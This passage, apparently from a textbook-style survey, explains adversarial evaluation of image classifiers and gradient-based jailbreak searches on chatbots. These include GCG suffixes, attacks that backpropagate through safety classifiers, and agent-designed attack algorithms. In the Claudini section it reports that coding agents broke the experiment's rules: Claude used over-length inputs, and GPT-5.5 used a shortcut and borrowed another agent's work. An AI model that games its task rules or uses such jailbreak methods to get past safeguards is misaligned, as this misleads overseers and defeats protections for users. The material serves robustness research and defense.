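In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. The defenses' designers had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set by each original paper. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and one of them, from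 Mądry's group, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

The seven defenses spoiled the gradient in three ways, and each needed a different remedy.

Some put a step in front of the classifier that has no useful gradient. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero. If the step $g$ roughly preserves the image, the attacker can run it normally in the forward direction and pretend, when calculating the gradient, that it did nothing:

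$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_{x'} f(x')\big|_{x'=g(x)}$$

A substitute gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. For example, *DRIFT* (2025) reports that robust accuracy with JPEG compression as the defense fell close to zero on four networks once the attack used a substitute gradient.

Other defenses transformed the image at random, so a gradient calculated for one draw was a poor guide to the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. A third group passed the image through a long optimisation loop before classifying it, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

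Masking can also arise unintentionally. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by letting it sample answers and rewarding the right ones. Under PGD it kept 56% accuracy, compared with 5% for an ordinary network of the same design. PGD made little progress because successive gradients pointed in inconsistent or opposing directions. Under a stronger gradient attack with different settings, the new network's accuracy fell to 16.7%, close to the ordinary network's 15.4%. Images built to fool the ordinary network cut the new one's accuracy to 8.3%, so harmful images existed that PGD had failed to find.

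Zou and colleagues then combined this training with adversarial training. Under the stronger attack, the combined model had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. But some masking evidently remained, since the combined model's accuracy was 46.9% on PGD images built on the model itself and only 22.6% on images built on a different adversarially trained network.

### AutoAttack

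Testers used to choose their own attacks and settings, often badly. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

Two of the four are versions of APGD, which sets its own step size, starting with large steps to search widely and shrinking them to refine the best image found. If each pixel may change by up to 8 levels and the attack runs for 100 steps, APGD starts with steps of 16 levels, enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. At steps 22, 41, 57 and several later checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

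The two versions differ in their loss. The first uses cross-entropy, which can vanish in the way described above. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{right}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss takes the logit of the strongest wrong class minus that of the right class, and divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If a cat picture gets logits of 12 for cat, 2 for dog and −3 for ship, its DLR is −10/15, or −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −1,000/1,500, which is still −0.67, so rescaling the logits doesn't shrink the gradient. The loss rises to zero as the logit of the strongest wrong class approaches that of the right class, and becomes positive once the model makes a mistake. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and tries nine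 wrong classes in turn. Carlini and Wagner's loss also avoids probabilities, but it has no denominator, so extreme rescaling could in principle still defeat it.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and the tester counts it as a success if that change is within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it can succeed on some models where attacks that use the cross-entropy loss fail.

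The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to an error, and repeats this for up to 5,000 queries. Gradient masking can't stop it, but on most CIFAR-10 models it finds fewer failures than a working gradient attack.

The table gives the accuracy in percent that each attack left on five of the models that Croce and Hein tested, labelled by the first author of each defense:

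| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined | Originally published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Wang, CIFAR-10 | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
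| Atzmon, MNIST | 99.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 | 97.35 |

Pang's model looked almost invulnerable when attacked using the cross-entropy loss, but the DLR loss produced attacks that fooled it on every image. FAB was the strongest single attack on Wang's model but had no effect on Xiao's, where Square Attack was the strongest. FAB is probably the easiest of the four attacks to do without. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits it to save computing time because it was much less effective on the models tested.

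Square Attack would be a poor choice on its own. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face-recognition network trained with a method meant to keep its training data private. The network kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.9% under either version of APGD.

The combined column counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose one attack fools the model on the first and second of four images, and another fools it on the second and third. Robust accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the model gets only the fourth image right under both, so the combined figure is 25%. Averaging the two results would give 50%, which is too high because an image isn't robust if any allowed change causes an error, whichever attack finds it.

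AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of the 49 models without random components, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. One MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from a test that used 180 restarts and much more computation. AutoAttack also lowered all nine published results for randomised defenses, seven of them by more than 10 points. Most of the researchers who published these results had tested their models with gradient attacks, so even specialists commonly used attacks that were too weak.

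Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later work supports this. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, wrote a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that brings the most new successes per extra step. They applied the resulting sets unchanged to 45 leading defenses and, for 29 of them, found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had reported.

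### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also accepts results from attacks written for a particular model and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of its entries with ordinary models to see how much accuracy on unaltered images they give up. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the average loss of accuracy against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture:

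| Images and budget | Accuracy without attack, top model | Robust accuracy, top model | Average accuracy given up, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best accuracy under AutoAttack has risen by about 31 points from the 44.04% of the model from Mądry's group. The top model still misclassifies about 6 of every 100 unaltered images, and the attack makes it misclassify another 18. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The L2 accuracies look better partly because the budget is smaller. The L2 budget of 0.5 is less than a third of the L2 distance produced by changing every value by 8/255.

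Compared with the best ordinary model of any kind, robustly trained models lose an average of 12.01 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.88 on ImageNet, but these losses partly reflect differences in architecture. The smaller figures in the table better estimate the accuracy lost to robust training. They are still approximate because Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the loss is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and stays at 8.52 on ImageNet, where every match was already exact.

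PGD alone still overstates how robust these models are. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for 21 robust ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 4/255. The models looked between 1.1 and 6.0 points more robust under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack, with a median difference of 2.5. For 17 of the 21, the difference was at least 2 points.

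The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two orders among 17 of the models. Two pairs swapped places. In one, a WideResNet led an XCiT network by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. PGD is therefore usually good enough for choosing among well-tested models. It is much riskier for a new defense, because masking can make the error as large as it was for Pang's model.

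### Checks a tester should run

The simplest check is to increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number from 10 to 500, and models trained with two of the methods it compared lost accuracy sharply. But a levelling off in accuracy doesn't show that the attack was strong enough. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, the loss tended to level off below what APGD reached, so the tester should also vary the step size and the loss function. If a single FGSM step lowers accuracy more than PGD does, PGD is probably stuck.

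A tester should also **increase the budget** far beyond the one used in the evaluation. With a budget of 128 levels per pixel value, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give all of these images the same answer, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, cannot exceed 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 40% with that budget has failed. The attack's success rate should also rise steadily as the budget grows, and reach 100% when there is no limit.

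**Attacks that need no gradient** show whether the gradient is the problem. Besides Square Attack, the tester can use adversarial images built on another model or try 100,000 random points within the budget. A white-box gradient attack should do at least as well as any of these. If it doesn't, the tester should suspect gradient masking, although a small shortfall may only mean that it needs more restarts.

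Most of these warning signs come from Athalye and colleagues, who said that the signs might not catch every case. But other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of them as free of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, particularly for defenses that add random noise inside the network.

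The remaining check is to **write an attack specifically for the defense**, using full knowledge of how it works. This takes skill and time, and no leaderboard can standardise it, but it has the best record. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial images by optimising against the statistic each one measured. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defenses with tailored attacks, and Nasr's group has since done the same to defenses for language models.

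## Using gradients to choose words

A tester can change a pixel's value from 120 to 121 without visibly changing the picture. Text does not allow such small steps, because the tester has to replace one whole token with another, such as "refund" with "umbrella". There are also about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token texts if the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and about 640,000 of them differ from any given one in a single token.

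Testers can use gradients on text because a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its later layers process. A tester with the weights can calculate how the loss responds to each of those numbers. But if the tester shifts the embedding of "refund" slightly, as FGSM would shift a pixel, the result matches no token. The tester could feed it directly into the model, but no user of the finished product could type it. Most gradient attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to decide which whole tokens to try.

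### Estimating the effect of a swap

The estimate rests on the same linear approximation as FGSM. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, then

$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e'-e)^\top \nabla_e L$$

To predict how replacing a word will change the loss, the tester subtracts the current word's embedding from the replacement's, multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of the gradient, and adds up the products.

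Suppose a tester wants a small open model to answer a question about the weather with the words "purple umbrella". The loss is 4.0, and the tester is considering three replacements for one token in the question. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers, and let the gradient be $(2, -1)$:

| Replacement | Change in the embedding | Predicted change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
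| "lamp" | (0, 1.2) | 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 |
| "river" | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9 |
| "seven" | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3 |

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every position in the text. The tester can then score each possible swap with just a multiplication like those in the table, and so rank the whole vocabulary without running the model again.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a news classifier that read text one character at a time. It chose combinations of character changes with a beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising partial results at each stage. With at most 10% of the characters changed, the classifier gave a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. The changes lowered human readers' median accuracy at sorting the articles only slightly,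 from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping whole words was much less successful, because it often changes the correct answer. For example, a film review's label should change when "good" becomes "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under these rules, attacks succeeded on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had originally classified correctly.

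*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* avoided this problem by adding words and leaving the original text unchanged. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the". It averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, uses the average to shortlist replacements for each filler word, and measures the actual loss of the shortlisted versions. Three added words reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the researchers had barred words that express an opinion.

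In another task, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. For pairs where it did, adding a single word reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 2%. This happened with three models, including one that the search had not used.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Attacks on chatbots can use the same token-forcing loss as the attacks on multimodal models. For a target text $t$ with $T$ tokens, it is

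$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

In the toy case, if the model gives "purple" a probability of 0.1 as its first word and "umbrella" a probability of 0.18 after "purple", the whole target has a probability of 0.018. Its negative logarithm is about 4.0.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined this loss with the swap estimate in a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They used it to jailbreak chatbots by searching for a suffix, a string of tokens added after the unchanged forbidden request.

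The researchers targeted only the opening of a compliant reply, expecting the model to continue in the same way. Targeting one complete answer would have ruled out others that would do equally well, while targeting just the first word was too loose, since a suffix could succeed by changing the subject.

With their standard settings, each round of GCG works like this:

1. **Calculate the gradient.** One backward pass gives the gradient for each of the 20 suffix positions.
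2. **Make a shortlist.** For each position, keep the 256 tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. **Draw a sample.** Pick 512 of these swaps at random and make 512 copies of the suffix, each with one token changed.
4. **Measure.** Run the model on every copy and calculate its real loss.
5. **Replace.** Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again, for 500 rounds.

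Measuring the real loss matters because a swap changes the input in one large step, and the linear estimate may not be accurate over that distance. In the toy case, suppose the tester tries the two replacements with the best predictions. "Lamp" is predicted to reduce the loss from 4.0 to 2.8, but the real loss is 4.3. "River" is predicted to reduce it to 3.1, and it does. The tester keeps "river", which raises the probability of the target from 1.8% to 4.5%. Relying on the predictions alone would have led the tester to choose "lamp", which lowers that probability.

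GCG differs from AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, in one small respect. AutoPrompt picks a single position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG tries swaps at all positions in the same round. Zou and colleagues compared both with two older methods that search through continuous values and convert the result into tokens. Each method had 500 steps to make a model reproduce a fixed string exactly, for 100 different strings:

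| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ (continuous) | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA (continuous) | 0% | 0% |

GCG and AutoPrompt tested the same number of candidates per round, so the difference in their results comes from which positions in the prompt the candidates changed. AutoPrompt chooses one position per round, and the round is largely wasted if that position has no good replacement.

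GCG can also build one suffix for many requests by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues found that it works better to start with one request and bring in the next only when the suffix succeeds on the earlier ones. Suffixes built on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

GCG requires a lot of computation. Running it for 500 rounds with 512 candidates each means evaluating 256,000 texts to find one 20-token suffix, whereas a 100-step PGD attack on an image needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

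### Mixing tokens

In a continuous relaxation, each position in the input holds a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single token. If a position is 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee", the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. The weights can change in small steps, so a tester can adjust them with ordinary gradient descent.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) applies PGD to these weights. After a gradient step, the weights usually no longer add up to 1, so the method moves them to the nearest valid mixture. Suppose a step produces weights of 0.9 for "tea", 0.4 for "coffee" and 0.05 for "milk". Subtracting 0.15 from each and setting negative values to zero gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1 and leave out "milk". The method repeatedly removes weak candidates in this way. A second correction limits how evenly the remaining weight may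 be spread.

The attack must consist of real tokens, so the tester usually takes the token with the largest weight at each position. This rounding can ruin the attack, because a mixture of 55% "tea" and 45% "coffee" may have a low loss when neither word alone does. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the mixture and its rounded version.

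The tokens can also change when the search result is converted to text and given to the model. If the search ends with the tokens "um" and "brella", the model may receive "umbrella" as a single token, which the search never tested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by converting the tokens to text and back.

Continuous methods are more promising than they looked in 2023, when PEZ and GBDA scored zero. The strongest algorithm in the *Claudini* study, discussed below, grew out of a newer continuous relaxation.

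### Backpropagating through a safety classifier

Token-forcing finds only failures that the tester can write down in advance. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) replaces the target text with a safety classifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a reply is safe. The paper's method, GBRT, lowers this probability by following its gradient back through the classifier and the reply into the prompt.

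As a harmless example, suppose a search is trying to lower the score from a politeness classifier. Raising the weight of "quickly" in the prompt by 0.1 raises the weight of "No" in the reply by 0.2, which lowers the politeness score by 0.06. The gradient of the score with respect to "quickly" is then −0.6, so the search gives that word more weight.

A model normally picks each token of its reply by a random draw, which has no gradient. GBRT gets around this with an approximation called the Gumbel softmax. This adds random noise to the scores of all tokens and converts them into weights, with most of the weight usually on one token. The model then takes the weighted mixture of tokens as its previous token and continues. GBRT treats the prompt the same way during the search, then keeps the most likely token at each position.

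Wichers and colleagues tested the method on LaMDA, a Google model, in a version with 2 billion parameters. During the search, prompts were 6 tokens long and replies 4. Because a search can learn to fool its own classifier, they also scored the results with a larger, independent one. The table gives the share of 200 prompts that were unique and drew a reply that the classifier rated unsafe, along with a readability score from two of the researchers:

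| Source of the prompts | Independent classifier | Classifier used in the search | Readability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 33% | 71% | 1.73 |
| GBRT with a penalty for improbable text | 86% | 94% | 2.29 |
| GBRT, classifier sees only the reply | 42% | 24% | 1.35 |
| Model trained by GBRT to write prompts | 20% | 22% | 2.89 |
| Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | 11% | 10% | 5.00 |
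| People, from an existing collection | 3% | 1% | not rated |

Plain GBRT's success rate fell by more than half, to 33%, under the independent classifier, so the method had clearly learned to exploit its own classifier. When the independent classifier was given only the replies, without the prompts, the rate fell further to 12%, the same as for reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent success therefore came from prompts that were themselves offensive.

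Some versions of GBRT also began producing German text. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the classifier, trained mostly on English, rated harmless German replies as unsafe, so they translated replies into English before the final scoring.

The version that penalizes improbable text holds up better, scoring 62% when the classifier saw only the replies. Wichers and colleagues think the penalty helped mainly by making the prompts more varied. On a LaMDA model with extra safety training, plain GBRT still succeeded with 18% of its prompts, compared with 1% for reinforcement learning. But the method needs gradients from both the classifier and the target model, and it probably can't find failures that appear only in long replies.

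### What the 2026 variants change

Most newer methods keep GCG's basic loop and change one part of it. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how swaps are shortlisted. GCG's estimate multiplies how well a swap points in the direction that lowers the loss by how far it jumps, so a long jump in a poor direction can outrank a short jump in a good one.

In the toy case, "lamp" has the largest predicted fall only because its embedding is so far away. Its cosine similarity with the ideal direction is 0.45, against 0.98 for "river" and 0.95 for "seven". TAO-Attack first keeps the swaps closest to the ideal direction, then favours those with a larger predicted fall. If it kept two candidates, it would drop "lamp" and favour "river".

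TAO-Attack changes the loss as well, because a model may write the forced opening and then refuse. Once the opening appears, the new loss also penalises any unwanted continuation the model has just produced. The full method succeeded on 100% of test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for GCG. I-GCG, an earlier improvement that still ranks swaps the old way, also reached 100%, so this test can't show which of the two is better.

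The shortlist need not be very accurate. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced the backward pass with a simple linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations. Their version of GCG still measured the real loss of every candidate. It processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second as ordinary GCG, with about the same success rate (for example, 50.9% against ordinary GCG's 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B). The tester has to fit a new formula for each model and type of target, so the method saves time only over many attacks.

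The position of the added tokens also affects the success rate. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the tokens before the request instead of after it. Success rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B. Moving finished tokens to the other end of the request sometimes helped too. On Vicuna-7B, tokens built to go before the request succeeded on 83% of requests in that position, and on 99% when the tester tried both positions. Testing only one position can therefore miss failures, although part of the gain from trying both comes from having a second attempt.

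GCG also uses all its steps on a single search, which may fail. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead split the usual 500 steps into ten searches of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for another 50 each. They chose these four using the average loss, the number of requests a suffix already worked on, and the loss on the hardest requests. The average alone can be misleading because easy requests still contribute to it after the attack has succeeded on them.

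With these changes, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. A good part of the gain came from the selection method. When Xiao and colleagues used the average loss to choose which searches to continue, and used all three measures only for the final choice, the rate was 65.2%.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidates from a diffusion language model instead of using the gradient. The diffusion model fills in blanks using the text on both sides. If the tester blanks out one word of "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?", it proposes words that make sense there, while GCG might insert a fragment of computer code. The target model then scores the candidates as before. The resulting prompts are readable, and the tester needs the target model's output probabilities but not its weights.

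### Claudini: agents that rewrite the search

*Claudini* (2026) automates the work of inventing such variants. Coding agents rewrote the search algorithm and never wrote attack text directly. The main agent, Claude Code running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started with a library of 33 published methods. In each round it read the code and results of earlier methods, wrote a new one, ran it on a computing cluster and used the result to plan the next.

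The agents had to make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using a 15-token input. Random targets have no meaning that an algorithm could exploit, so a low loss has to come from better searching. Every method had the same amount of computation, $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Claude ran 100 experiments, starting on Qwen-2.5-7B and switching to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled.

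The researchers also gave the older methods a fair chance. They took the 25 best and tuned the settings of each with Optuna, a standard program for the purpose, for 100 trials per method. Claude's sixth attempt already beat the best result of all this tuning. These are the token-forcing losses on Qwen-2.5-7B, where lower is better:

| Method | Loss on the targets used in development | Loss on new targets |
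|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method, tuned with Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best method by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best method by GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best method by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best method by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.5 found the shortcut in the table, which was to start the search with the ten target tokens already in the 15-token input. This gave a loss of only 0.04 on new targets but did not improve the search itself. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

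The algorithms also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was not used to develop them. It is an open model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The tester tried to make it print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithms by Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. On the 8-billion-parameter version, they reached 84% and 92%. Claude's algorithms also outperformed the older ones in a separate test against a safety filter.

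The algorithm transferred here, but the tester still had to run it on Meta-SecAlign, with full access to the weights, to find an input that worked. The result is therefore not evidence that text built on one model will fool another.

The agents depended heavily on earlier work. Claude's best loss on the development targets was 0.12 when it had the full library of methods and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. For GPT-5.5, the loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents had internet access in these runs, and Claude used it to find one of the missing methods.

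Most of the gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. Claude merged two of its earlier versions of a continuous relaxation with a technique from another method that rescales the gradient inside the network. Its best algorithm was one of 46 versions that differed from this merged algorithm only in their settings. The new ideas were mostly ways to continue when the search got stuck, such as changing some tokens at random when the loss had stopped falling.

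Agents of this kind need supervision. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began using inputs longer than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. The loss on the development target fell sharply, but the methods were no better on new targets. In another run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude agent working on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers rewound the run.

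*Claudini* argues that a new defense should at least survive attacks by such agents. The argument is strong for defenses whose weights are available to the tester, because the agents beat 25 tuned methods with far fewer trials. The study also casts doubt on older comparisons between attacks. Tuning alone reduced the strongest published method's loss on new targets from 4.02 to 2.45, so a new attack may beat an untuned one because of its settings.

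### Access, readability and transfer

All the methods in this section except Greedy Coordinate Diffusion need the weights of some model. A tester who has only a product's replies depends on transfer from an open model, which is very uneven. Eddoubi and colleagues built suffixes on each of five open models and tried them on all five. The table gives the share of 100 requests for which the extra tokens worked either before or after the request:

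| Built on | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

Whether a suffix transfers depends more on the model being attacked than on the model it was built on. Vicuna failed on at least half of the requests regardless of the suffix's source, but no suffix built on another model worked on Llama-2. A direct attack on Llama-2 succeeded on 41% of requests, so a tester who tried only transferred suffixes would have wrongly concluded that it was immune.

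Commercial models varied just as much in 2023. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They had built the suffixes on Vicuna, which had learned from ChatGPT's replies, and they suggest that this made the OpenAI models more vulnerable. In one run, success on other companies' models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling.

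GCG's suffixes are also mostly gibberish, so simple filters for improbable text can detect them. A gibberish suffix can prove that a model can fail, but it reveals less than a readable prompt does about what ordinary users might type.

Nasr and colleagues had a low opinion of gradient attacks on text, partly because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Results on newer models support this view. Ciosek and colleagues ran ordinary GCG with the same procedure on two models, and it succeeded on 49.4% of one set of requests to Qwen2.5-3B but only 5.0% of those to the newer Qwen3-4B. On a second set, the figures were 60% and zero.

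*Claudini* suggests that poor algorithms and settings caused some of this unreliability. But its attacks tried to make models output short fixed texts, and success at this is easier to define and measure than success at getting a model to complete a forbidden task. For now, a failed gradient attack on text is much weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of a well-run PGD attack on an image classifier.

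## Random variation and the search for rare failures

A tester can also work without gradients, or without any feedback. The tester changes an input at random, runs the model, records whether it failed, and picks the next change at random too, ignoring the result. Random changes rarely find the worst input, but they are a good way to estimate how often a model fails.

### What a clean result shows

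Suppose the shop's tester sends the chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen customer messages and finds no false statement about refunds. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is a rounded value of $-\ln 0.05$. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the chatbot answers 10,000 customers a day, it could still make up to about ten false statements daily. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

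Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from medicine, where a small trial may show no cases of a serious side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of language models. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, the rule puts an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, 520 requests would still produce no failures 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 requests, or about 300,000 if the true rate is one in 100,000.

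These figures are valid only if the tests are independent, but many test sets contain groups of prompts written from the same template. If the model handles one prompt in a group correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly, so each additional prompt adds less information. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

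Sampling several replies to each prompt can also make a failure rate hard to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 said that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company sampled five replies to each prompt, and one of the four prompts produced bad replies about half the time. Kaur points out that the card reports the share of prompts that failed, while users are affected by the share of replies that fail, which nobody can calculate from the published numbers.

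A clean result on ordinary customers' messages puts no limit on how often the chatbot would fail with somebody who is trying to trick it. One failed search for such failures can be stronger evidence on that question than thousands of clean random tests. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Random testing to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far. But if the search also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. A tester therefore has to know how the search performs on other models, and few developers publish this. The tester must also count the whole search as one test, because a hundred wordings that are each based on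 the last reply are not independent.

### Consistency under harmless changes

Random testing can also measure whether a model that gets something right will get it right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Within a family, the researchers changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but kept the task and its difficulty the same.

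Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the usual chance that at least one of $k$ tries is right, and also pass^k, the chance that all $k$ are right. With $c$ correct answers out of $n$, it is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, any four of those tries include at least one correct answer. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the wrong answer, so the model's pass^4, the chance that all four are correct, is 33%. The strictest measure multiplies pass^4 across the four questions in a family, so it requires 16 correct answers.

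| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
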